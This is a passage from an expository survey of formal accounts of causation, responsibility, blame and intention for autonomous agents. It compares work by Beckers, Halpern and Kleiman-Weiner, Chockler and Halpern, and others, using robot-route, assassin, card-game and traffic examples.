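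Responsibility in this sense is necessary for blame but not sufficient, because blame also depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly separates the two because mitigating information can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

### What should the agent have tried to avoid?

The belief condition is circular because it uses "responsible" to define responsibility. To fix this, we have to specify what the agent should have been trying to make less likely. Beckers compares two earlier answers, one from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees and another that draws on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines the ingredients of moral responsibility but not responsibility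 itself. All the probabilities below are the ones the agent assigns before it acts.

| Account | When the action is a cause | When the belief condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | It is a necessary element of a set of conditions that directly guarantees the outcome | Another action was less likely to *cause* the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | It meets Halpern's 2015 definition | Another action made the outcome itself less likely |
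| Beckers | It leads to the outcome through a chain of such elements, and some alternative would not have done so by the same path | Another action made the outcome less likely, or left it equally likely but was less likely to cause it |

Beckers tests the belief conditions with an example in which two assassins each control a switch, and either switch is enough to set off a bomb. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second switch to make sure the bomb explodes. The first switch stays off, and the bomb explodes.

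By turning on the second switch, the second assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but lowered the probability of causing one from 0.6 to 0.4. The second probability fell because, if the first switch is on, one detonator works whatever the second assassin does, and another works only if the second switch is off. In that case, leaving the second switch off would have helped to set off the bomb, and turning it on would have contributed nothing. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the second assassin is not responsible, which is hard to accept about someone who made sure that a bomb would explode.

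The probability of causing the outcome still matters when the outcome is certain whatever the agent does. Suppose two assassins shoot at the same victim, each certain that the other will shoot, and the first bullet to arrive kills. Neither could have made the death less likely, so neither meets the condition based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. That condition would leave nobody responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. The faster assassin is responsible under Beckers's definition because they could have avoided causing the death without making it more likely.

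Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the opposite result in a similar case. Jones poisons Smith, but otherwise Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Jones had been certain of this, they would assign Jones no blameworthiness for the death, even though Jones intended it. They think this is reasonable, and that in realistic cases nobody can be certain of such a backup. But a small doubt adds only a little blameworthiness. If Jones were 99% sure of the backup, the score would be 0.01, so Beckers's result seems better here.

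The accounts also disagree about causation. Braham and van Hees use game theory, in which the players' strategies determine the outcome directly, so they can't represent one bullet arriving before another. Halpern's definition can, but it has trouble with a variant of the prisoner case in which A loads a gun for B, B doesn't fire it, and C shoots the prisoner only because B didn't. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held fire and the prisoner would have lived. Halpern's definition therefore counts A's loading as part of a cause, although nobody fired that gun, while Beckers's definition excludes it.

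### Adding, removing and hiding a safe route

The robot's responsibility depends more on which options it had than on these disagreements. Suppose a longer route from I0 to I3 passes only through safe locations, so the robot never ends up vulnerable if it takes that route. The direct route through I1 and I2 leaves it vulnerable with probability 0.46. If the robot knows this, takes the direct route to save time, and ends up vulnerable, it is responsible under all three accounts.

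If we remove the detour, the log stays the same. So do the causes found by working backwards through it, because that method doesn't account for routes the robot didn't take. But if the robot has to leave I0, the direct route is now its only option. It can't have believed that another action would be safer, so it isn't responsible. If we restore the detour but leave it off the robot's map, the robot could have avoided the harm but didn't believe it could, so again it isn't responsible.

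*Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) discusses a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. If its brakes had failed and barriers lined both sides of the road, its software could not have prevented the collision. If the car could have run off the road but lacked the information to know this, its ignorance might also be an excuse, though a weaker one if it could have got that information from other vehicles or nearby cameras. Similarly, the robot sent a message from I0 before setting off, and if it could have used that message to ask for a newer map, its ignorance is a weaker excuse.

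Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle culpable ignorance by replacing the probabilities the agent actually assigned with those it should have assigned. A driver who has drunk several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely, but we wouldn't judge the driver by that estimate.

*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) gives beliefs less weight. It adopts the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's view that the relevant causal link is an increase in the outcome's objective chance. By that measure, the hidden detour counts as much as the visible one. The concern raised in the paper is that people could escape responsibility by citing what they expected others to do. That is a good reason to distrust convenient beliefs, but it doesn't show that a robot should have taken a route it had no way of finding.

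Removing the detour also may not leave the robot without a safe alternative, because it could have stayed at I0. If staying counts as an option, the robot had a safe alternative in all three versions, and Beckers's belief condition holds in each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same difficulty with someone who acts at gunpoint. The person had no real choice if refusing and dying isn't counted as an option, but intended what they did if it is.

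Their degree of blameworthiness makes this less of a problem by including costs. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, it is:

δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

Here δ is how much more probable φ is under a than under a′, or zero if it isn't more probable. The extra cost is how much more a′ would have cost than a, or zero if no more. N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The final score is the highest over all the alternatives.

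Suppose the direct route has a cost of 0, the detour has a cost of 2, and staying at I0 has a cost of 9 because the robot fails its task. Let N be 10. The direct route scores 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.368 compared with the detour, and 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.046 compared with staying.

| The detour | Was the move to I1 a cause? | Responsible, if the robot has to leave I0? | Responsible, if it may stay? | Blameworthiness, if it may stay |
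|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and on the map | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.368 |
| Doesn't exist | Yes | No | Yes | 0.046 |
| Open but not on the map | Yes | No | Yes | 0.046 |

The scores in the last column distinguish a robot that ignored an easy alternative from one whose only alternative was to give up. But the scores depend on N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that choosing N is somewhat subjective.

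The modeller also has to distinguish the actions the robot could choose from the alternatives used to test for causes. An action with only one possible value in the model can't be a cause under Halpern's or Beckers's definition, so the causal model should keep "doesn't enter I1" as a possible value even if the robot was never free to choose it.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern use "responsibility" for something closer to a degree of causation. If an action is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If the action isn't a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1, because changing it would change the result. When the candidate wins 11–0,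 five other votes would have to change before changing any one vote could change the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Suzy is about to throw her rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely. The bottle may already be broken (responsibility 0), Billy's rock may hit at the same moment as hers (1/2), hers may hit first (1), or Billy may not throw (1). Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

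We can do the same for the robot at I1 as it decides to go on to I2, not knowing whether it is already vulnerable:

- With probability 0.10 it is already vulnerable, and the move has degree 0.
- With probability 0.36 it is unharmed and becomes vulnerable at I2, and the move has degree 1.
- With probability 0.54 it stays unharmed, and the move has degree 0.

The robot's degree of blame for the move is 0.36. If it had checked its condition first, its degree of blame would have been 0.40 after the result "unharmed" and 0 after "vulnerable". If we take the average after the trip, when we know that the robot ended up vulnerable, we get 0.78, the same as the probability that the move was a cause. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use the beliefs an agent had before acting, those it should have had, and those it had afterwards. An investigator who reports a degree of blame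 needs to say which beliefs it is based on.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They consider President Truman partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but think that deciding whether dropping the bombs was morally wrong requires examining the alternatives. The robot's 0.36 is the same whether turning back would have delayed it by a minute or ruined its mission.

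Beckers's own degree of responsibility compares the chosen action with the safest one available. It measures how much the chosen action raised the probability of the outcome, then adds the increase in the probability of causing the outcome, multiplied by a weight α. A robot that knowingly passes up the detour scores 0.46 + 0.46α. Beckers doesn't fix a value for α, so the scores are more useful for ranking cases than on their own.

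### Evidence that the agent meant to do it

Deliberate harm usually counts as worse than careless harm. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action if the outcome would have been the same whatever it did. The robot would still have taken the direct route, because it is shorter, even if the detour would have left it equally vulnerable, so it didn't intend to become vulnerable.

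This test requires knowing what the agent prefers. Some older AI systems store their goals explicitly, but a trained neural network generally doesn't. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, therefore look for evidence of intention in behaviour. They model the situation as a Markov decision process and calculate three probabilities of reaching the event from each state: P_agent under the agent's actual policy, and P_max and P_min under the policies most and least likely to reach it. They then define two measures:

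- scope of agency = P_max − P_min
- intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency is how much the agent could have influenced the event. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring it about and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it. The method averages both over the states leading up to the event, and states with more scope count for more in the average quotient. If the scope is too small, the result is inconclusive because the agent could hardly have changed what happened.

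Cano Córdoba and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the car's view. They require a scope of at least 0.5, and count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. To keep the comparison fair, they exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope was only 0.18, so there wasn't enough evidence to judge whether it hit the pedestrian intentionally.

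They then generated similar scenarios by changing how slippery the road was, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved, and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the average scope reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which they took as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. They also tested two other driving policies in the same setting. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which is evidence against intention. The other was still near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so they could not draw a conclusion about it.

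The extra scenarios were useful because the three policies looked similar in the original accident, where none of them could do much. But a high quotient doesn't distinguish malice from indifference, since a car whose software ignores pedestrians may drive much like one that is trying to hit them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the agent believes, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

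The robot example shows how serious this problem is. If the detour is open and we compare only policies that lead to I3 without doubling back, the probability of vulnerability at I0 is highest for the direct route, at 0.46, and lowest for the detour, at 0. A robot that takes the direct route to save time therefore has an intention quotient of 1. Only the scope of 0.46, just below the threshold, keeps the method from finding evidence that the robot meant to become vulnerable. If we also include policies that go back and forth between I1 and I2 until the robot is vulnerable, P_max rises to 1 and the quotient falls to 0.46. The result therefore depends heavily on which policies the investigator considers reasonable.

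*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the same two measures for any outcome that a logical formula can describe. An investigator could therefore test whether the robot's behaviour fits other aims, such as reaching I3 within four steps. If it fits that aim just as well, the case that the robot intended to become vulnerable is much weaker.

### Two robots, one bad reaction

Suppose two robots run the same program and have the same map, which shows the detour, but both take the direct route. One becomes vulnerable at I2 and the other arrives unharmed. Under Beckers's definition, only the first is responsible for becoming vulnerable, since the second never did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is the same for both, because it depends only on what they could have expected beforehand.

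The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". Nagel called luck in how things turn out "resultant luck". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of two drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one has a child in front of the car. Most people blame that driver more. But they also tend to accept the Control Principle, which holds that we should judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. The drivers differ only in whether a child was in front of the car, which neither controlled.

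One argument for judging both robots alike is that an outcome is usually just evidence about the choice. We may blame a successful murderer more than an unsuccessful one because success suggests greater determination. With two copies of the same program, the outcome provides no such evidence, because we already know that they made the same choice for the same reasons. David Enoch compares moral judgement with judging a basketball coach's choice of player for the last shot. Whether the choice was rational depends on the odds at the time, not on whether the ball went in. Matt Talbert adds that we shouldn't have to settle on a theory of causation before deciding how blameworthy someone is. This is a strong point because theories of causation often disagree about who caused what.

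Michael Moore argues that actually causing harm makes a person more blameworthy. He thinks this best explains why we resent people more when they cause harm and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He also argues that in everyday speech "luck" means something freakish. A gunman whose bullet hits its target isn't lucky just because no hurricane blew it off course. By this standard, if a robot comes to harm on a route with a 46% risk, the harm is hardly a matter of luck.

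Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something a bystander wouldn't, and perhaps to want to make amends. Defenders of the Control Principle can accept this, since feeling a special connection to a harm doesn't make anyone more blameworthy for it.

A bigger difficulty for them is that luck affects much more than outcomes. Nagel points out that people don't control their circumstances or their characters either, and that little would remain to judge if we excluded everything that depends on luck. The robot didn't control whether its map showed the detour. If we excuse it for not knowing about the detour, its responsibility depends on luck even before the environment reacts.

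In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, participants who compared two scenarios that differed only in their outcome tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one scenario blamed the agent more if the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they also judged that agent to have been more negligent. An accident investigator normally sees only the bad outcome, because robots that arrive safely aren't investigated. It would help to ask how the same choice would have looked if the trip had gone well.

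Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility seems the best way to treat the two robots. The first robot is responsible for more things, because it caused a harm, but both are responsible to the same degree. An operator who thinks the choice was bad should therefore correct both programs, though only the first robot needs repair. People make a similar division, according to research by Fiery Cushman that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite. They judge how wrong an action was largely by the agent's state of mind, but whether they want to punish the agent also depends on what the action caused.

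### Can the environment's reaction be the cause?

If the two robots did the same thing and only one came to harm, the environment's reaction passes the but-for test as a cause of that harm. Suppose the robot came through I1 unharmed and became vulnerable at I2. If we keep the move to I2 but change the reaction from Vul to NotVul, the robot arrives safely. Whether the reaction can formally be a cause, separately from the robot's action, depends on the model. Halpern's definition doesn't allow hidden variables to be causes, so the modeller would have to represent the reaction as an ordinary variable. In the situation calculus, the cause is the whole action execution, which includes the reaction.

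The robot's move is still one of the causes, because without it the environment would have had nothing to react to. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* describes the psychologist Bernard Weiner's model, in which people first assess whether an outcome has personal or situational causes. The robot's vulnerability has both, since it resulted from the robot's own move and the environment's reaction.

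The environment's reaction meets Beckers's causal condition, but the environment isn't responsible because it has no beliefs and doesn't control its reactions the way an agent controls its actions. Its contribution also doesn't reduce the robot's responsibility. A robot that knew about the detour is responsible even though it wouldn't have been harmed without a bad reaction from the environment. If the robot didn't know about the detour and couldn't have found out, it may be that nobody is responsible, as is true of many accidents.

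That verdict would be wrong if "the environment" included someone who made a choice. A robot may become vulnerable at I2 because an attacker is waiting there. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat everyone except the agent under investigation as part of the environment. They argue that, as long as the probabilities are accurate, it doesn't matter to the agent whether the others are following a plan or moving at random. This is reasonable for judging the robot, but an investigator who stopped there would overlook the attacker's responsibility.

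### The machine, its designer or its operator

These accounts mostly apply their tests to the machine, but they don't expect the machine to bear all the consequences. Beckers considers responsibility in this sense only one part of the wider question of accountability. Dastani and Yazdanpanah assign responsibility to an AI system or to parts of it. By "the vehicle" they mean the software that drives the car, so failed brakes are not part of the agent they are judging. They leave actual cases to the courts, and mention that the owner or manufacturer might have to pay if the car breaks a traffic law. Cano Córdoba and colleagues look for intention in the machine but want to hold its manufacturer to account. They would hold the manufacturer to a higher standard if the machine caused harm intentionally than if the harm was negligent or accidental.

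Judging only the machine can let its designer avoid responsibility. Dastani and Yazdanpanah imagine a manufacturer that programs a car to put its passengers' safety first, so that the car never treats running off the road as a real alternative to hitting a pedestrian. They leave open whether this would excuse the car. It would be a poor excuse, because a designer could then protect any machine from criticism by giving it a strong enough preference against the safer option. Even if we accept the excuse for the car, it doesn't cover the manufacturer, which had alternatives when it chose those preferences and could have foreseen the results.

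An investigator can apply Beckers's three conditions to people as well. If the operator knew about the detour and left it off the map, the robot may not be responsible for taking the direct route, but the operator may be. The investigator can't establish the operator's responsibility from the robot's log, because it lists only what the robot did.

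## Dividing responsibility among several agents

If an attacker is waiting at I2, whether the robot becomes vulnerable there depends partly on the attacker's decision, so an investigator has to divide responsibility between the robot and the attacker. The investigator also can't safely assume that everything else would have stayed the same if the robot had acted differently. If the robot had turned back to I1, the attacker might have followed it. The log doesn't record what the attacker would have done, so the answer depends on what we assume about how the attacker makes decisions.

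### Steps that nobody carried out

A team can fail because one of its members did nothing. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, apply Halpern's 2015 definition to such failures. A team plan specifies which agent does each task and which tasks have to come first. For each task t, the model has the equation:

pf(t) = en(t) ∧ in(t)

Here pf(t) means that someone performed task t, en(t) that earlier tasks had made t possible, and in(t) that the agent assigned t intended to do it.

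Their example is a road upgrade in which one contractor lays cables for traffic signals and another then surfaces the road above them. If the cables are in place but the road has no surface, nothing prevented the surfacing contractor from doing its work, so by the equation it did not intend to. This lack of intention caused the failure, and the surfacing contractor's degree of responsibility is 1.

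Suppose the surfacing contractor also has a job to do before anyone can lay cables, and neither contractor does anything. An agent's degree of responsibility is the highest possible value of m/k, where k is the number of variables we have to change or hold fixed to make the plan succeed, and m is the number of changed variables the agent controls. If the cable contractor was willing to work, the cause consists of the surfacing contractor's two failures, and the cable contractor's degree is 0. If the cable contractor was also unwilling, we have to change three intentions, so the cable contractor's degree is 1/3 and the surfacing contractor's is 2/3.

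We can't observe whether the cable contractor was willing to work, because it never got the chance. If the probability that it was unwilling is p, its degree of blame is p/3. Alechina and colleagues suggest that we may want to presume agents are willing unless there is evidence otherwise, which makes the blame 0.

Because the plan specifies what each agent was supposed to do, this approach can treat omissions as causes, which a search through executed actions can't do. It is also practical to compute. If there is only one way to meet each task's preconditions, the time needed to find an agent's degree of responsibility grows only polynomially with the size of the plan.

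The equation doesn't account for bad luck, however. Suppose the surfacing contractor turns up on time and the paving machine breaks down. The task was possible and nobody performed it, so under the model the contractor counts as unwilling. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume agents are able to do their tasks. One could add a variable r(t) for the environment's reaction, so that pf(t) = en(t) ∧ in(t) ∧ r(t). The cause would then be the breakdown, which no agent controls. But someone who sees only an unfinished road couldn't tell a breakdown from unwillingness, and would again need probabilities.

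### When agents respond to each other

In a team plan, each agent's intentions come from outside the model, so no agent changes its actions in response to what another did. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) drops this assumption. In the processes it studies, each agent sees only part of the situation. The agent combines what it sees with what it remembers into an "information state", which its policy uses to pick an action. The agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the process's next state.

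To turn such a process into a structural causal model, they give every random step its own hidden variable U and make the rest deterministic. For agent i at time t, the equations are:

- state: S_t = g(S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, U)
- observations: O_t = g(S_t, U)
- information state: I_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t−1}, A_{i,t−1}, O_{i,t}, U)
- action: A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U)

The functions g differ from line to line. A context now fixes all the randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices. If we change one action and solve the equations again, the other agents respond to the change according to their policies.

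This settles every outcome in advance, as Finzi and Lukasiewicz did for a single robot, so the verdict again depends on how the modeller sets up the hidden variables. For their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues choose models that have a property called counterfactual stability. In these models, a different action could have led to a different result only if it makes that result more likely relative to the actual one. If a robot dropped a jar with its left hand, and each hand drops half the jars, stability implies that the right hand would certainly have dropped this jar too, as if the jar had been wet.

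### Changing the definition of a cause

Triantafyllou and colleagues think that existing definitions of causation take too little account of why agents acted as they did. In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will do so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If we remove only the first poisoning, the assassin poisons the water at the second chance instead. We have to change both actions to save the victim, so the but-for test counts both together as the cause of death, which is odd because the second action was not poisoning the water.

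Halpern's definition handles this case by holding the second action fixed, but it has trouble with another. A bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives, so under the definition the bodyguard's choice was a cause of the death. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Disregarding abnormal situations doesn't help. The victim survives only if the poison and antidote are in the same drink, which is abnormal given what the assassin wants, so even the poisoning would no longer be a cause.

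Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that we could change to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent that took it would still have been in the same information state after the changes. Otherwise, it is only a "contingency", a change we have to suppose to see the effect of the cause.

In the first example, the assassin would have found unpoisoned water at the second chance, so leaving it alone is a contingency and the first poisoning is the cause. In the second example, changing the assassin's action alone saves the victim. The bodyguard's choice is not part of the cause, because a set containing both the assassin's action and the bodyguard's choice isn't a smallest set. For the same reason, a robot's choice of route would not be a cause if an attacker watched which way it went and waited there. This seems right, but only because we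 have stipulated the attacker's policy. An investigator usually knows where the attacker waited, but not where the attacker would have waited if the robot had taken another route.

### From causes to degrees

The measure m/k gives the assassin with two chances a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, because we have to change one action and make an assumption about another. It gives an assassin who would have given up after the first chance a degree of 1. Agents could therefore lower their responsibility by being more determined to do harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of k, so both assassins have a degree of 1.

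They also replace the maximum with an average. For each cause c and each way of showing that it is a cause, let m_c and k_c be the agent's two numbers and b_c a weight. The agent's degree is:

Σ b_c × (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c

The weights can count each distinct cause once, count every alternative that would have changed the outcome, or be larger for alternatives that would have improved the outcome more. The agents' degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1.

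They tested this on the card game Goofspiel, played in teams of two. Each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round a prize card appears, everyone plays a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the prize's value in points. The agents under investigation, Agent 0 and Agent 1, form one team, and the other belongs to the environment. The aim is to identify which of the agents' plays caused them not to win.

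In one five-card game, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, every player matched each prize with a card of the same value, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 combinations of a cause and a way to show it. In one, Agent 0 caused the draw by playing a 5 in the first round. Playing a 1 instead would have lost the most valuable prize but won the game by one point, presumably because the opponents tend to play lower cards once they are ahead. Agent 0 could hardly have known this, so causing the draw is not evidence that it played badly.

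The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. Applying the older measure to the 19 combinations gives Agent 0 a degree of responsibility of 1 and Agent 1 a degree of 1/2. Averaging over all 19 with equal weights gives Agent 0 about 0.32 and Agent 1 about 0.61, because Agent 1 had more ways to change the result. An investigator who reports only the final numbers leaves out the choice of measure, which here determines which agent ranks as more responsible.

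They then simulated 50 games for each deck size from four to eight cards. In at least half of the six-card games, in which the agents make 12 plays in total, Halpern's definition treated two or more plays as part of a cause when they should have been contingencies, and the but-for test did so for three or more. Correcting such errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined total that reached 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

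Those percentages come from the most extreme games. The "errors" are departures from principles that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed themselves, so the experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but not that their definition is correct. They also assumed full knowledge of the hidden variables and the agents' policies, and searched every alternative.

### Following an effect through the other agents

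The group's later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), examines how an action would have made a difference. The group simulates a patient with sepsis, for whom an AI system recommends treatments that a clinician can override. In one run, the treatment fails. The group estimates that the patient would have recovered with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment. For this estimate, they no longer assume that the hidden variables are known, but sample values consistent with the log.

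Part of this effect would have come from the patient's body and part from the later decisions of the clinician and the AI. To separate the two, the researchers suppose that the patient still gets the original treatment at step 10, but that the clinician and the AI later act as they would have after the other treatment. The probability of recovery is then about 0.37. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.45 to the patient's own response.

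They divide the 0.37 between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The rule adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and each agent's share is its average contribution across those orders. Without such a rule, the shares may not add up to the total. Across 8,728 alternative actions from simulated failures, the separate effects of the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%.

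The researchers suggest using these shares to limit blame. A clinician can be expected to foresee how a patient will respond, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will, so the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. This is a useful refinement, but the shares go to whoever acts on the world directly. In another experiment, a language model gives instructions to two simulated robots. When one robot picks up a different object, the model tells it to deliver the object somewhere else, and the robot obeys, yet the model's share of the effect is zero. Under the same rule, a manager whose orders other people carry out would have no share.

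### Moves made at the same time

Agents in the situation calculus normally act one at a time. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) lets them act simultaneously by making each step a single action, called a "tick", that contains one move by every agent. The usual search for achievement causes still works, but it returns whole ticks, including moves that made no difference.

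To remove these, Karimian and colleagues replace as many moves as possible with "wait", which has no effect, while making sure the tick still produces the outcome. They then work backwards as before from the moves that remain, which form a minimal set. If a tick contains more than one minimal set, each starts its own causal chain.

In their version of the bottle story, Suzy's stones are small and she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy needs only one:

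| Time | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Picks up two stones | Does something else |
| 1 | Throws | Picks up a stone |
| 2 | Does something else | Does something else |
| 3 | Throws | Throws |

The bottle breaks at time 3. Either Suzy's or Billy's throw at that time would have been enough without the other, so there are two minimal sets. Suzy's throw at time 3 works only because she has already thrown once and still has a stone, so her chain is picking up the stones at time 0 and throwing at times 1 and 3. Billy's chain is picking up his stone at time 1 and throwing it at time 3, so neither chain includes anything from time 2.

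This is a case of overdetermination, because each child has a separate chain that was sufficient by itself. Similarly, if a candidate needs six votes and gets seven, each of the seven possible groups of six voters is a minimal sufficient set. Each chain contains only as many moves in each tick as were needed. Halpern's definition, by contrast, makes the match and the lightning in the dry forest a joint cause.

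Preemption works as it does for single actions. If Suzy had made her second throw at time 2, Billy's throw at time 3 would have come too late to be in any chain.

### Causal, strategic and combined responsibility

An agent that did nothing can never be in a causal chain, but it may have been able to prevent the outcome. Karimian and colleagues therefore define several kinds of responsibility for groups of agents, where a group may have only one member:

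- **Causal responsibility:** every member made a move, other than waiting, in the same complete causal chain.
- **Active strategic responsibility:** the group's strategy guaranteed the outcome whatever anyone else did, no smaller part of the group could have guaranteed it, and the outcome was avoidable if the group had chosen differently.
- **Passive strategic responsibility:** the outcome occurred, and the group had another strategy that would have prevented it, given the strategies that everyone else was following.
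- **Combined responsibility:** the group has both causal and passive strategic responsibility.

Active responsibility is rare when success depends on another agent. If we treat the environment as another player, the robot isn't actively responsible for becoming vulnerable at I2, because the environment could have left it unharmed.

The main example is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink, and a waiter serves it. If the waiter didn't, one of the killers would serve it a moment later. A guard could intervene but does nothing.

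| Group | Causal | Passive strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

Combined responsibility seems to give the right result, since it picks out the killers. But the waiter, oddly, has none only because a killer was ready to serve the drink instead. The definitions don't consider what anyone knew, so even a waiter who knew about the poison would have no combined responsibility, while an innocent waiter would have it if there were no backup plan. The backup plan also never appears in the log, because nobody had to use it.

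One killer could have prevented the attempt by leaving out the poison, so any larger group that includes this killer could have prevented it too. The killer and the waiter also both made moves in the same causal chain, so the pair has combined responsibility, although the waiter alone doesn't. Karimian and colleagues note that passive responsibility spreads to larger groups in this way, and recommend looking at the smallest such groups. This excludes the waiter, but it also treats the killers separately, since each could have prevented the attempt alone. Karimian and colleagues leave open how to divide a group's responsibility among its members, and how to take knowledge and intentions into account.

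The gap between causal and strategic responsibility also depends on what counts as a cause. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani's *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) turns a structural causal model into a game in which the agents' moves are interventions on variables. Kerkhove's *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that a group is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy in that game to prevent the outcome. By the but-for test, the guard's failure to intervene was a cause of the attempt, but Karimian and colleagues exclude it because they count only moves that helped to produce the outcome. The result linking but-for causes to strategies covers only deterministic models without loops, so it doesn't yet apply when the environment can react in several ways.

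### Getting in another agent's way

Karimian and colleagues' approach requires a neutral move that has no effect and is always available. Traffic has no such move, since a car that stops may block the one behind it. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) instead compares each agent's move with a prescribed one, called a "move de rigueur", such as "stay where you are" or "keep moving". The prescribed moves must not lead to a collision if every agent follows them.

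The measure depends on how many collision-free moves agent j has, given what the others do. Let n be this number if agent i makes its actual move, and n* the number if agent i makes its prescribed move instead. The responsibility of i for the state of j is:

(n* − n) / n*

George and colleagues limit the result to between −1 and 1. A positive value means that i left j fewer options than it should have, which they call assertive, and a value of 1 means that j has no safe move left. A negative value means that i left j more options, which they call courteous.

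In their grid-world example, two cars are in the same lane and the prescribed move for both is to stay put. If the left car stays, the right car has six feasible moves. If the right car stays, the left car has four, because it has less room. The cars then make one of three pairs of moves:

| What the cars do | Options left to the right car | Left car's responsibility | Options left to the left car | Right car's responsibility |
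|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move apart | 7 | −0.17 | 5 | −0.25 |
| Both move one cell right | 5 | 0.17 | 5 | −0.25 |
| Move towards each other and collide | 5 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.25 |

When the cars collide, the right car has the higher value because it took away one of only four options, while the left car took away one of six. But the values also depend on the prescribed moves. If both cars should have moved two cells to the right, moving one cell right makes the left car courteous, at −0.25, and the right car assertive, at 0.17. The right car is now holding up the left one, even though the cars' actions haven't changed.

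The measure doesn't depend on whether anyone is harmed. In another example, a car drives up fast behind a second car at a junction while a third car crosses in front. The fast car's responsibility for the car ahead is 0.7 whether it hits that car, the car ahead moves forward and avoids any collision, or the car ahead moves too far forward and hits the crossing car. It falls to 0.4 if the crossing car stays where it is, even though the fast car does the same thing. So the measure removes the effect of luck in outcomes, but not of luck in what other agents decide to do.

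The metric is more a measure of how much one agent restricted another than a test of what caused a collision. It gives every option equal value, so blocking the only move the other driver would have thought of counts no more than blocking any other. It also covers a single moment, which leaves out earlier events and the agents' beliefs. George and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable prescribed moves for every situation is difficult, and that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

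### One robot is unlucky and another does nothing

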